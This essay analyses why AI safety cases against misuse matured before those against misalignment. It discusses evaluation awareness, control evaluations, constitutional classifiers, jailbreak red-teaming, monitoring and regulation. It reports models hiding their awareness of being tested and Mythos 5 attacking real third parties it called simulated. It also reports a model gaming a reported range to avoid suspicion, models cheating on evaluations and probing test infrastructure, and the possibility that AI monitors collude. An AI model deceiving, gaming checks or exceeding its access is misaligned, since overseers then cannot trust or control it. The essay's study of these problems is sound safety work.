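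In an alignment test, the model being tested is the possible opponent, and recent models often notice that they are being tested. According to the think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a developer that relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have heard about very few of them. The highest figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, so this figure does not show how often the model was certain.

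Anthropic has tried to measure whether evaluation awareness affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator could connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A user of the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026), objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

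Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, as one would expect, but it can also give the model an excuse for doing real damage. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave badly when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. During UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers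 saw similar results in models from other companies.

The best objection to the first premise is that testers can take the role of the model. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, a red team prompts or retrains a model to attempt a stand-in for serious harm and measures how far it gets past the monitors and access controls. Whether the model recognises the test hardly matters, because the testers have told it to misbehave. This method applies misuse red-teaming to misalignment and can produce the same kind of curve.

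However, a control evaluation tests only the containment, not whether the model would misbehave without instructions. It also assumes that a model told to misbehave tries as hard and as cleverly as one pursuing its own aim. If the monitors are AI models too, they might deliberately not report what they see. The premise is therefore a strong objection to any argument that a model is well-intentioned, but a much weaker objection to an argument that the model couldn't do much harm even if it weren't.

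### Topics that fit on a list

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a method in which staff write a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss, such as a rule that allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. A model then generates large numbers of example conversations, both allowed and prohibited, and the developer trains classifiers on them. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

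The 2026 version needs much less computation. A simple probe screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, which has to be computed anyway, and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that considers the request and the answer together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds about 1% to the computation required, and in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Both stages only have to recognise what the answer is about, which is far easier than judging whether it is correct.

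This works less well in cybersecurity. The same request to find a flaw in a piece of software could come from the person who maintains it or from someone who wants to break into it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which cover cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI models, fired on about 5% of a user's natural queries. That is 100 times the rate Anthropic measured on Sonnet 4.5, although Mowshowitz's figure is a rough estimate across all three subjects and Anthropic's is a count. Filters make mistakes in biology too. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, the user Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The chat shut down in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring", and Sotala suspected that the setting's genetically engineered catgirls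 had triggered the filter.

These errors weaken the premise, but a company can count them and accept more of one kind to get fewer of another. Fable 5 handed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, which made false alarms less disruptive. Mowshowitz thought the practical alternative to this crude filter was using the older model for every request.

It is hard to say what a filter for misalignment should look for. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes what early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did in internal tests. In one, the model had to delete files to rewrite some code, but the user had forgotten to provide the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. In another, it came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read, then gave a range that was "tight but not implausibly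 tight" to avoid suspicion. Coding assistants ordinarily empty files and report ranges, and a filter that blocked these actions would make the product useless. The actions were wrong here because of what the user wanted and what the model knew. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to finish its assigned tasks and had no separate hidden goal, and the final version seemed to behave better.

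Developers can't list every case, so alignment training has to carry over to situations nobody thought of. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that it sometimes does. Training older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test without improving the results of separate audits.

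That last result supports the premise. Developers can improve a classifier directly by collecting examples of what they fear, training on them, and measuring the improvement. Applied to alignment, the same approach raised the score without broader improvement. Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a researcher's summary, not a measurement, but it came seven months after the more hopeful findings from the same company.

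Employers can't list every way an employee might misbehave either, so they rely on general rules, such as not using a colleague's password. Developers can write similar rules for models and add to the list when something new goes wrong. UK AISI reported its incident in August 2026, and by late September it had an evaluation that measured unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than the company's earlier models. But the list grew after the harm, and general rules need a judge who can tell when someone has broken them. Shah and colleagues compare that task to a person trying to decide whether a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is good. Their proposed remedy, in which copies of the model point out flaws in each other's work, depends on the copies doing so honestly.

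### What a failed attack is worth

Anthropic first tested its classifiers against human attackers in a two-month exercise, whose rules the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any jailbreak they liked on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the prototype. To win, they had to get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic counted 183 active participants and more than 3,000 hours of work, and offered rewards of up to $15,000, but nobody won. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and participants in a later bug bounty, which paid people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak.

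*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the 2026 system got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand. Some successful jailbreaks also make the model less useful, and Anthropic saw accuracy on a test of graduate-level science drop from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied between jailbreaks, which worried the company because an attacker might find one that reduces accuracy less.

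UK AISI's results are less favorable to the industry, since its red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. More encouragingly, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later of two leading systems released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

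The gap between several hours and 1,700 hours partly reflects differences in the systems tested and in what counted as success. UK AISI counted how often the model complied with harmful requests and warned that the information provided might not be accurate or usable by a novice, whereas Anthropic required detailed answers to every question. The attackers' skill probably mattered too. These figures also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

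So a failed attack can't show that a safeguard has no holes, and given this record, it would be foolish to believe that any safeguard has none. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because a failed attack can show roughly how much effort it takes to find a hole, and the misuse safety case was designed to use that estimate.

A little probability shows why a clean alignment test is worth less. Let $d$ be the chance that a test would reveal a problem if there were one, and suppose that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the odds that there is a problem become

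$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1-d).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team would find a serious weakness nine times out of ten. Its failure cuts the odds of such a weakness to a tenth. Now take a misaligned model that misbehaves nine times out of ten when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fraction $q$ of scenarios, then

$$d = 0.9(1-q).$$

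At $q = 0.43$, a clean result roughly halves the odds of misalignment. At $q = 0.96$, $d$ is 0.036, and even odds of misalignment become 0.964 to 1, which is practically no change. (The measured rates of 43% and 96% come from different tests, and neither shows that the model always behaves well when suspicious. This is a bad case, not an estimate.)

If the model's lapses in suspicion are independent, running more scenarios should help. With $d = 0.036$, a hundred clean results would multiply the odds by $0.964^{100}$, or about 0.026, which is better than the red team's result. But if the model has learned to recognise its developer's style of writing tests, the hundredth scenario adds almost nothing to the first. Even without evaluation awareness, a model that misbehaves in one conversation out of a thousand would pass a hundred scenarios about nine times out of ten.

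Alignment researchers can estimate $d$ by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether other researchers can find it. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI wrote, as a personal view, that they usually can today, at least when the model is aware of the goal. Taylor also thought that models which deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, and called the present state of oversight "Not great, not terrible". This view is a serious objection to the premise, because it implies that current tests are fairly sensitive and that a clean result is informative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models, which should be some evidence that those models don't sabotage research.

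Taylor warned that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode", since more capable models will be better at subversion and will do work that is harder for people to check. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Still, today's testers do usually find problems. By July 2026, UK AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treated its counts as lower limits because its monitor may miss cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Results like these are strong evidence that a model does not behave fully as intended, but finding no problems remains weak evidence that none exist.

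### The case that Anthropic could not make for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had hoped not to depend on that step alone. In November 2025, Bowman described the plan the company had explored before writing its pilot sabotage report. It would make three largely independent arguments: that the model was unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it was unwilling to, and that the company would prevent it if it tried. Independence makes such a plan attractive because, if each argument had a one in ten chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand.

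For Claude Opus 4, none was strong enough to stand by itself.

- **Unable.** Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Simple sabotage did not require more ability than Opus 4 had.
- **Unwilling.** This argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden bad intentions waiting to come out, but could not exclude rare cases in which something in a conversation threw it off its normal character and gave the altered version a chance to do damage.
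- **Prevented.** Bowman thought that researchers knew what a good argument would require. No leading AI company had built all the necessary infrastructure, and there were awkward trade-offs with privacy and response time.

The case consisted of a few dozen smaller claims, combined differently for each pathway to harm. Most of the work was finding out who inside Anthropic would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and whether an automatic alert would wake anyone up. This meant talking to hundreds of people. One problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, turned out to matter for two or three pathways.

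This episode only partly supports the claim that misalignment is the harder problem. The argument about willingness failed for the reason given in the third premise, but the argument about prevention failed because companies had not finished building monitoring systems that they knew how to specify. More engineers might have fixed much of that, so the incentive explanation fits this second failure at least as well as the difficulty explanation.

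More engineers may not be enough for long. Bowman's colleagues could still rely on Opus 4's limits in complex tasks, but newer models have fewer of these limits. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that covert capabilities were stronger and that two of its main claims had weakened somewhat, but held that its conclusions still had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but worried that a company that only ever argues from its last report may dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

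### After the safeguards fail

The fourth premise is that companies have time to react to misuse. A company that discovers a hole in its safeguards can block accounts, limit a model to vetted customers or withdraw it. It can also hold a model back from the start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Transformer, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly.

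Misalignment may leave less room for this, because the company is itself a user of the model. Stein-Perlman was particularly worried about a future model that hacks its developer's data centre or otherwise gains power during internal use. Inc. Russia reported that UK AISI's leaders wrote to the prime minister at the end of November 2026, warning that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. Outsiders then learn about the models' abilities late. The average OpenAI researcher was already directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. A company can switch such agents off, but it would lose a great deal of work.

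There is little evidence of actual harm before release. Early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules inside Anthropic, but the stakes were fairly low. Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in UK AISI's tests, but Anthropic had already released it by then. These cases show that a model can do damage in testing, where people are supposed to be watching, but not that it can do so faster than a company could respond.

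Restricting access also works against misalignment. A model without an internet connection can't attack third parties over the internet, even if it is misaligned. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is.

Misuse isn't always reversible either. A company can close an attacker's account but can't take back the answers it has already given. It must also notice the problem, and Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice that its biological classifiers were off for some contractors. Theft is worse, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Misuse and misalignment still differ in who would be trying to keep the company from noticing. Someone misusing an API can hide only their own conversations, while a misaligned model that works on the company's monitoring code, or acts as one of its monitors, could interfere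 with the monitoring. This matters more as companies delegate more of that work to models, so the premise is stronger now than it was in mid-2025, when companies began to base their misuse arguments on safeguards.

### Easier only through a company's own service

All four premises assume that attackers must use the model through the company. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals and run it without classifiers, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI assessed this method for open protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but was not confident that it would survive further training.

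Open models are also close behind closed ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. By mid-2026, AISI had found that two recent Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Models first needed biological safeguards between May and August 2025. If a lag of four to eight months also holds for biology, equally strong open models became free to download at some point between September 2025 and April 2026. Safeguards on a company's newest model might then protect the public for several months, while those on its older models would add very little protection. Shah and colleagues likewise point out that if one developer adds safeguards and others don't, an attacker can switch to a model without them.

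The argument for difficulty may still hold. A safety case concerns a system in a stated setting, and a company can honestly show that its own service adds little risk when other models are available. The premises hold up fairly well for that purpose, particularly for biology. They explain why a company would find it easier to write a convincing argument about misuse than about misalignment, but they give much less reason to think that society will find misuse easier to prevent.

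Misuse also looks easier partly because of the cases being compared. Biological misuse through an API is about the easiest form of misuse to make a safety argument about, because the list of topics is short and an attacker needs many answers. People usually compare it with misalignment in general, including models that run code inside the company for days. A chatbot with no tools and no role in research would be a fairer comparison, and the argument that it could not sabotage its developer would be short. Cyber misuse through a company's own service, by contrast, shares one of misalignment's main problems, which is that the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on facts that aren't in the text.

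If difficulty drives maturity, safeguards for biology should be ahead of those for cybersecurity within the same company. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the type of request, and that biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories. But this finding reflects companies' effort as well as their success. They may have made more progress in biology because the topics are easier to recognise, or because they chose to work on it first.

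## Commercial demand and regulation

A company might work on misuse first because that work lets it sell a product. Once Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4 needed biological safeguards, having classifiers ready let it release the model and immediately start earning back what it had spent on them. Spending the same amount on looking for hidden goals would have brought no extra sales, because Anthropic was not holding the model back over hidden goals.

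### What a release is worth

The clearest example came in November 2026, in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, because its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. The pause would last until the classifiers improved. Anthropic kept updating its existing Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

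A pause like this makes work on classifiers very valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn $100 million a week and that 100 extra engineers cost $2 million a week. If they work for ten weeks and bring the release forward by six, the company spends $20 million to gain $600 million of earlier sales. Few research projects offer such a return, and Anthropic had new public shareholders who might care about it. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later.

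In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic transferred people from several teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company accepted these false alarms so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

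Developers also have to answer the misuse question by a model's release date. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time.

Most customers don't want the safeguards, which weakens this account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the protections too broad. It had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it said hurt it with customers. The pressure to build safeguards therefore came mainly from Anthropic's decision not to release the model without them. Commercial demand doesn't explain that decision, though it does explain why a company would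 hurry once a release depends on classifiers.

Fear of scandal and lawsuits is one possible reason that safety arguments about misuse matured first. If somebody used a chatbot to plan a mass killing, its developer could lose customers and face years of litigation, and a record of thousands of hours of red-teaming might help show that it had taken reasonable care. But a developer whose model broke into another company's computers by itself could face similar losses and lawsuits. Another possible reason is that Anthropic made releases depend on safeguards because it believed it could build them. In that case, the commercial pressure was real, but it existed because the problem was relatively easy.

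By late 2026, worries about alignment could hold up valuable work too. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic restricted internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

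Misalignment research now has some of the commercial demand that misuse research has had since 2025. If misalignment arguments improve quickly as a result, that will support the incentive explanation. The comparison will be imperfect, because a company can tell fairly directly when a misuse classifier has improved, while Amodei's condition for ending the training delay leaves much more to judgement. That condition was that Anthropic be satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

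### Where safety spending settles

Some AI safety advocates argued in 2026 that a company spends on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself in sales, reputation or avoided trouble. If a charity then funds similar work, the company can cut its own spending and end up with the same amount of safety.

A small model makes the argument easier to examine. Let $s$ be the company's spending on one kind of safety work and $x$ the spending of outside funders on the same kind. Let $v$ be what assurance is worth to the company, and $k$ how much assurance a given proportional increase in spending buys. If the returns diminish in a simple way, the company chooses $s$ to maximise

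$$kv\ln(s+x)-s,$$

which gives

$$s = kv-x,$$

as long as outsiders spend less than $kv$. Suppose $kv$ is $60 million. With no outside money, the company spends $60 million. If a foundation gives $10 million, the company spends $50 million and the total doesn't change.

The advocates described a similar balance in awareness of risk. Visible incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work, which reduces the number of incidents. A funder who prevents small, visible failures may therefore only delay that response. The advocates concluded that outside money does more good where companies have little reason to spend, for example on ambitious alignment research or campaigns for new laws.

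If they are right, each kind of safety argument settles at its own level, and the gap exists because the level for misuse was higher. They thought that companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophic risk until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Spending on alignment should have risen after that, and there are some signs that it did. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved from teams that make models more capable to projects that included alignment. However, the move was part of the pretraining delay, and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

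In the model, spending depends on the product of $k$ and $v$, so a company may spend more on assurance against misuse either because it values that assurance more or because it finds it easier to obtain. The argument therefore can't settle whether incentives or difficulty explain the gap.

It is also unclear whether companies spend only what profit requires. Anthropic wrote its pilot sabotage report although neither its policy nor a release required one. One could reply that the report improved Anthropic's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits did so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect.

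Recruitment may well be a strong incentive, because there are few top researchers and many of them care about catastrophic risk. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much the practice mattered. The claim that spending follows commercial interest also predicts very little if a benefit to reputation can explain any safety work after the fact. It is more useful when it specifies the interest in advance, as it does with releases.

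### Alignment also sells

The strongest commercial evidence against the incentive explanation is that alignment research helped create the chatbot industry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made models much better at doing what users wanted. Without such training, a model might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

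Companies that sell AI agents have an even more direct interest in alignment. A business can't let an agent handle its records unsupervised if the agent might leak customers' personal details. Nor does it want code that passes a test only because the agent hard-coded the expected answer. Some people in the field think alignment is the main obstacle to selling agents for office work. Misuse safeguards, by contrast, mostly inconvenience customers. If customer demand decided which safety arguments matured first, those about misalignment should have matured before those about misuse.

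But customers pay for good behaviour that they can observe. A software company can count how often an agent deletes a failing test and switch to a competitor's agent if the number is too high. It has much less reason to care whether the agent would sabotage its developer's safety research if it got the chance, and it couldn't check anyway. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to make models behave well in ordinary use, but little commercial incentive to produce the evidence about rare or hidden behaviour on which arguments about severe misalignment depend.

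Human feedback has the same limitation, since it rewards answers that look good to the people rating them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that as models improve, people increasingly have to rate work they may not fully understand. A company could make its product steadily more pleasant to use without learning much about what the model would do when nobody could check its work.

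This reply works well for chatbots but gets weaker as customers give agents longer tasks. A bank that lets an agent work unsupervised for a week would have reason to pay for evidence that it doesn't cheat when it detects no monitoring. Commercial demand for some kinds of misalignment assurance should therefore grow, though customers would probably want evidence about harm to themselves more than evidence about harm to the developer or the public.

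### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues compared incentives more systematically. They sorted safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into 11 approaches, and considered how far each could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Three of these approaches roughly correspond to work on either misuse or misalignment.

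| | Robustness | Safety evaluations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers avoid systems that behave unpredictably | A good result supports a claim of safety, but a bad one may embarrass the company | Smaller benefit, because most of the danger was in future systems |
| Regulation | Regulators may demand proof of reliability in fields such as surgery and driving | Governments increasingly required such tests | Hard to regulate directly, since much power-seeking is legal, but liability for accidents could help |
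| Usefulness | Companies can sell reliable systems for higher-stakes work | Testers may learn how to make a model more capable | Some methods could make agents less capable and less valuable |

All three incentives favoured robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks, over research on power-seeking. Usefulness is the most important of the three. A method that stops a model from acquiring resources or persistently pursuing a goal may also make it worse at managing a supply chain, so a company could lose money if the method worked.

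The analysis has some weaknesses as evidence about the gap. It rests on the researchers' judgement instead of company budgets, and deliberately leaves out the values of companies' leaders and staff. Its categories also don't separate misuse from misalignment. Robustness, for example, covers both users who trick a model and models that behave badly in unfamiliar situations. To illustrate damage to a company's reputation, Delaney and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which developed an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, embarrassing Microsoft without anyone needing to misuse the product. And improving human feedback, which is alignment research by most definitions, had strong commercial incentives and accounted for more of the papers in their survey than any other approach.

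Research on human feedback is a problem for a simple incentive explanation. Companies had good commercial reasons to do this alignment research and did a lot of it, but it didn't give them a mature argument about misalignment. Perhaps the incentives favoured the wrong kind of alignment research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use and neglect more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Alternatively, companies may have concentrated on ready-to-use methods because no others worked.

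Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more motivated to study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned. Anthropic has since used such models in its risk reports, so either the incentives changed more than forecast or the company did the work for other reasons. The entry on reputation is out of date. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues could treat the danger from power-seeking as mostly in the future, but since the summer of 2026 companies have had to explain publicly why their models broke into other organisations' systems.

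### Which risks the official texts cover

Regulation could have favoured safety arguments about misuse if governments asked companies about weapons and cyberattacks but not about loss of control. The texts only partly support this idea.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the powerful models it covered by giving examples of the dangers they might pose, and loss of control was among them from the beginning. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

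The order required developers of such models to report on their training, weight security and red-teaming. Until the government produced its own guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had already run in areas including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, the last of which is closer to misalignment. But the order set no level of safety that a model had to reach for misuse or misalignment, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

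The EU's AI Act of 2024 required evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, filled in many of the details. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, they must propose their own acceptable level in advance, justify it, and report to the EU's AI Office. The procedure is the same for misuse and for loss of control.

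California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is if anything more detailed about misalignment. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
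- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second of these could involve a malicious user, a misaligned model or both. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover the possibility that a model evades oversight while the company is using it internally. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including any in which a model deceives its developer to undermine controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

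The American federal order of June 2026 was much narrower. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It addresses neither loss of control nor biological weapons. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

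The order rules out mandatory licences, though Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Amodei thought the order too weak. Eight days after Trump signed it, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In this case, Anthropic wanted the rules to cover loss of control, which the government had left out.

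### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government soon went beyond its voluntary framework. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

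The official reason was the danger of foreign military use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the concern in detail. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Both accounts concern misuse, and they are compatible because a foreign agency using the public model would have to get past its safeguards to obtain the most dangerous help.

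Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

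Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

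The episode shows both the value and the limits of a misuse argument. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, UK AISI and others on thousands of hours of red-teaming, but this did not prevent the order. There was no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak had to be before a government should act, and Anthropic argued that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

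The existing methods helped end the dispute because Anthropic could, within 18 days, train a classifier against a particular behaviour and let government researchers test it. If officials had instead feared that Mythos 5 was hiding dangerous goals, Anthropic could have offered more monitoring or tighter limits on what the model could do, but no quick test would have shown that the goals were absent.

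The government's motives are open to some doubt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If they were, the episode is weaker evidence of which risks governments take most seriously. Other companies would still have learned that a reported jailbreak can get a product taken off the market.

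### Which came first, the rules or the safeguards

By September 2026, official attention had widened again. After several companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the six companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

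| Official text or action | Misuse | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | Report test results on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities | Part of the definition of covered models; report test results on self-replication | Mandatory reporting, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Assess and limit risks from weapons and cyberattacks | Assess and limit by the same procedure | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
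| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Manage the risk of expert help with weapons | Manage the risk of evading control; report dangerous deception of the developer | Binding |
| US order, June 2026 | Government tests of cyber capabilities | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Prevent use by foreign military intelligence | Not part of the stated ground | Binding on one company |
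| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks | Monitor alignment; prevent unintended hacking | Voluntary |

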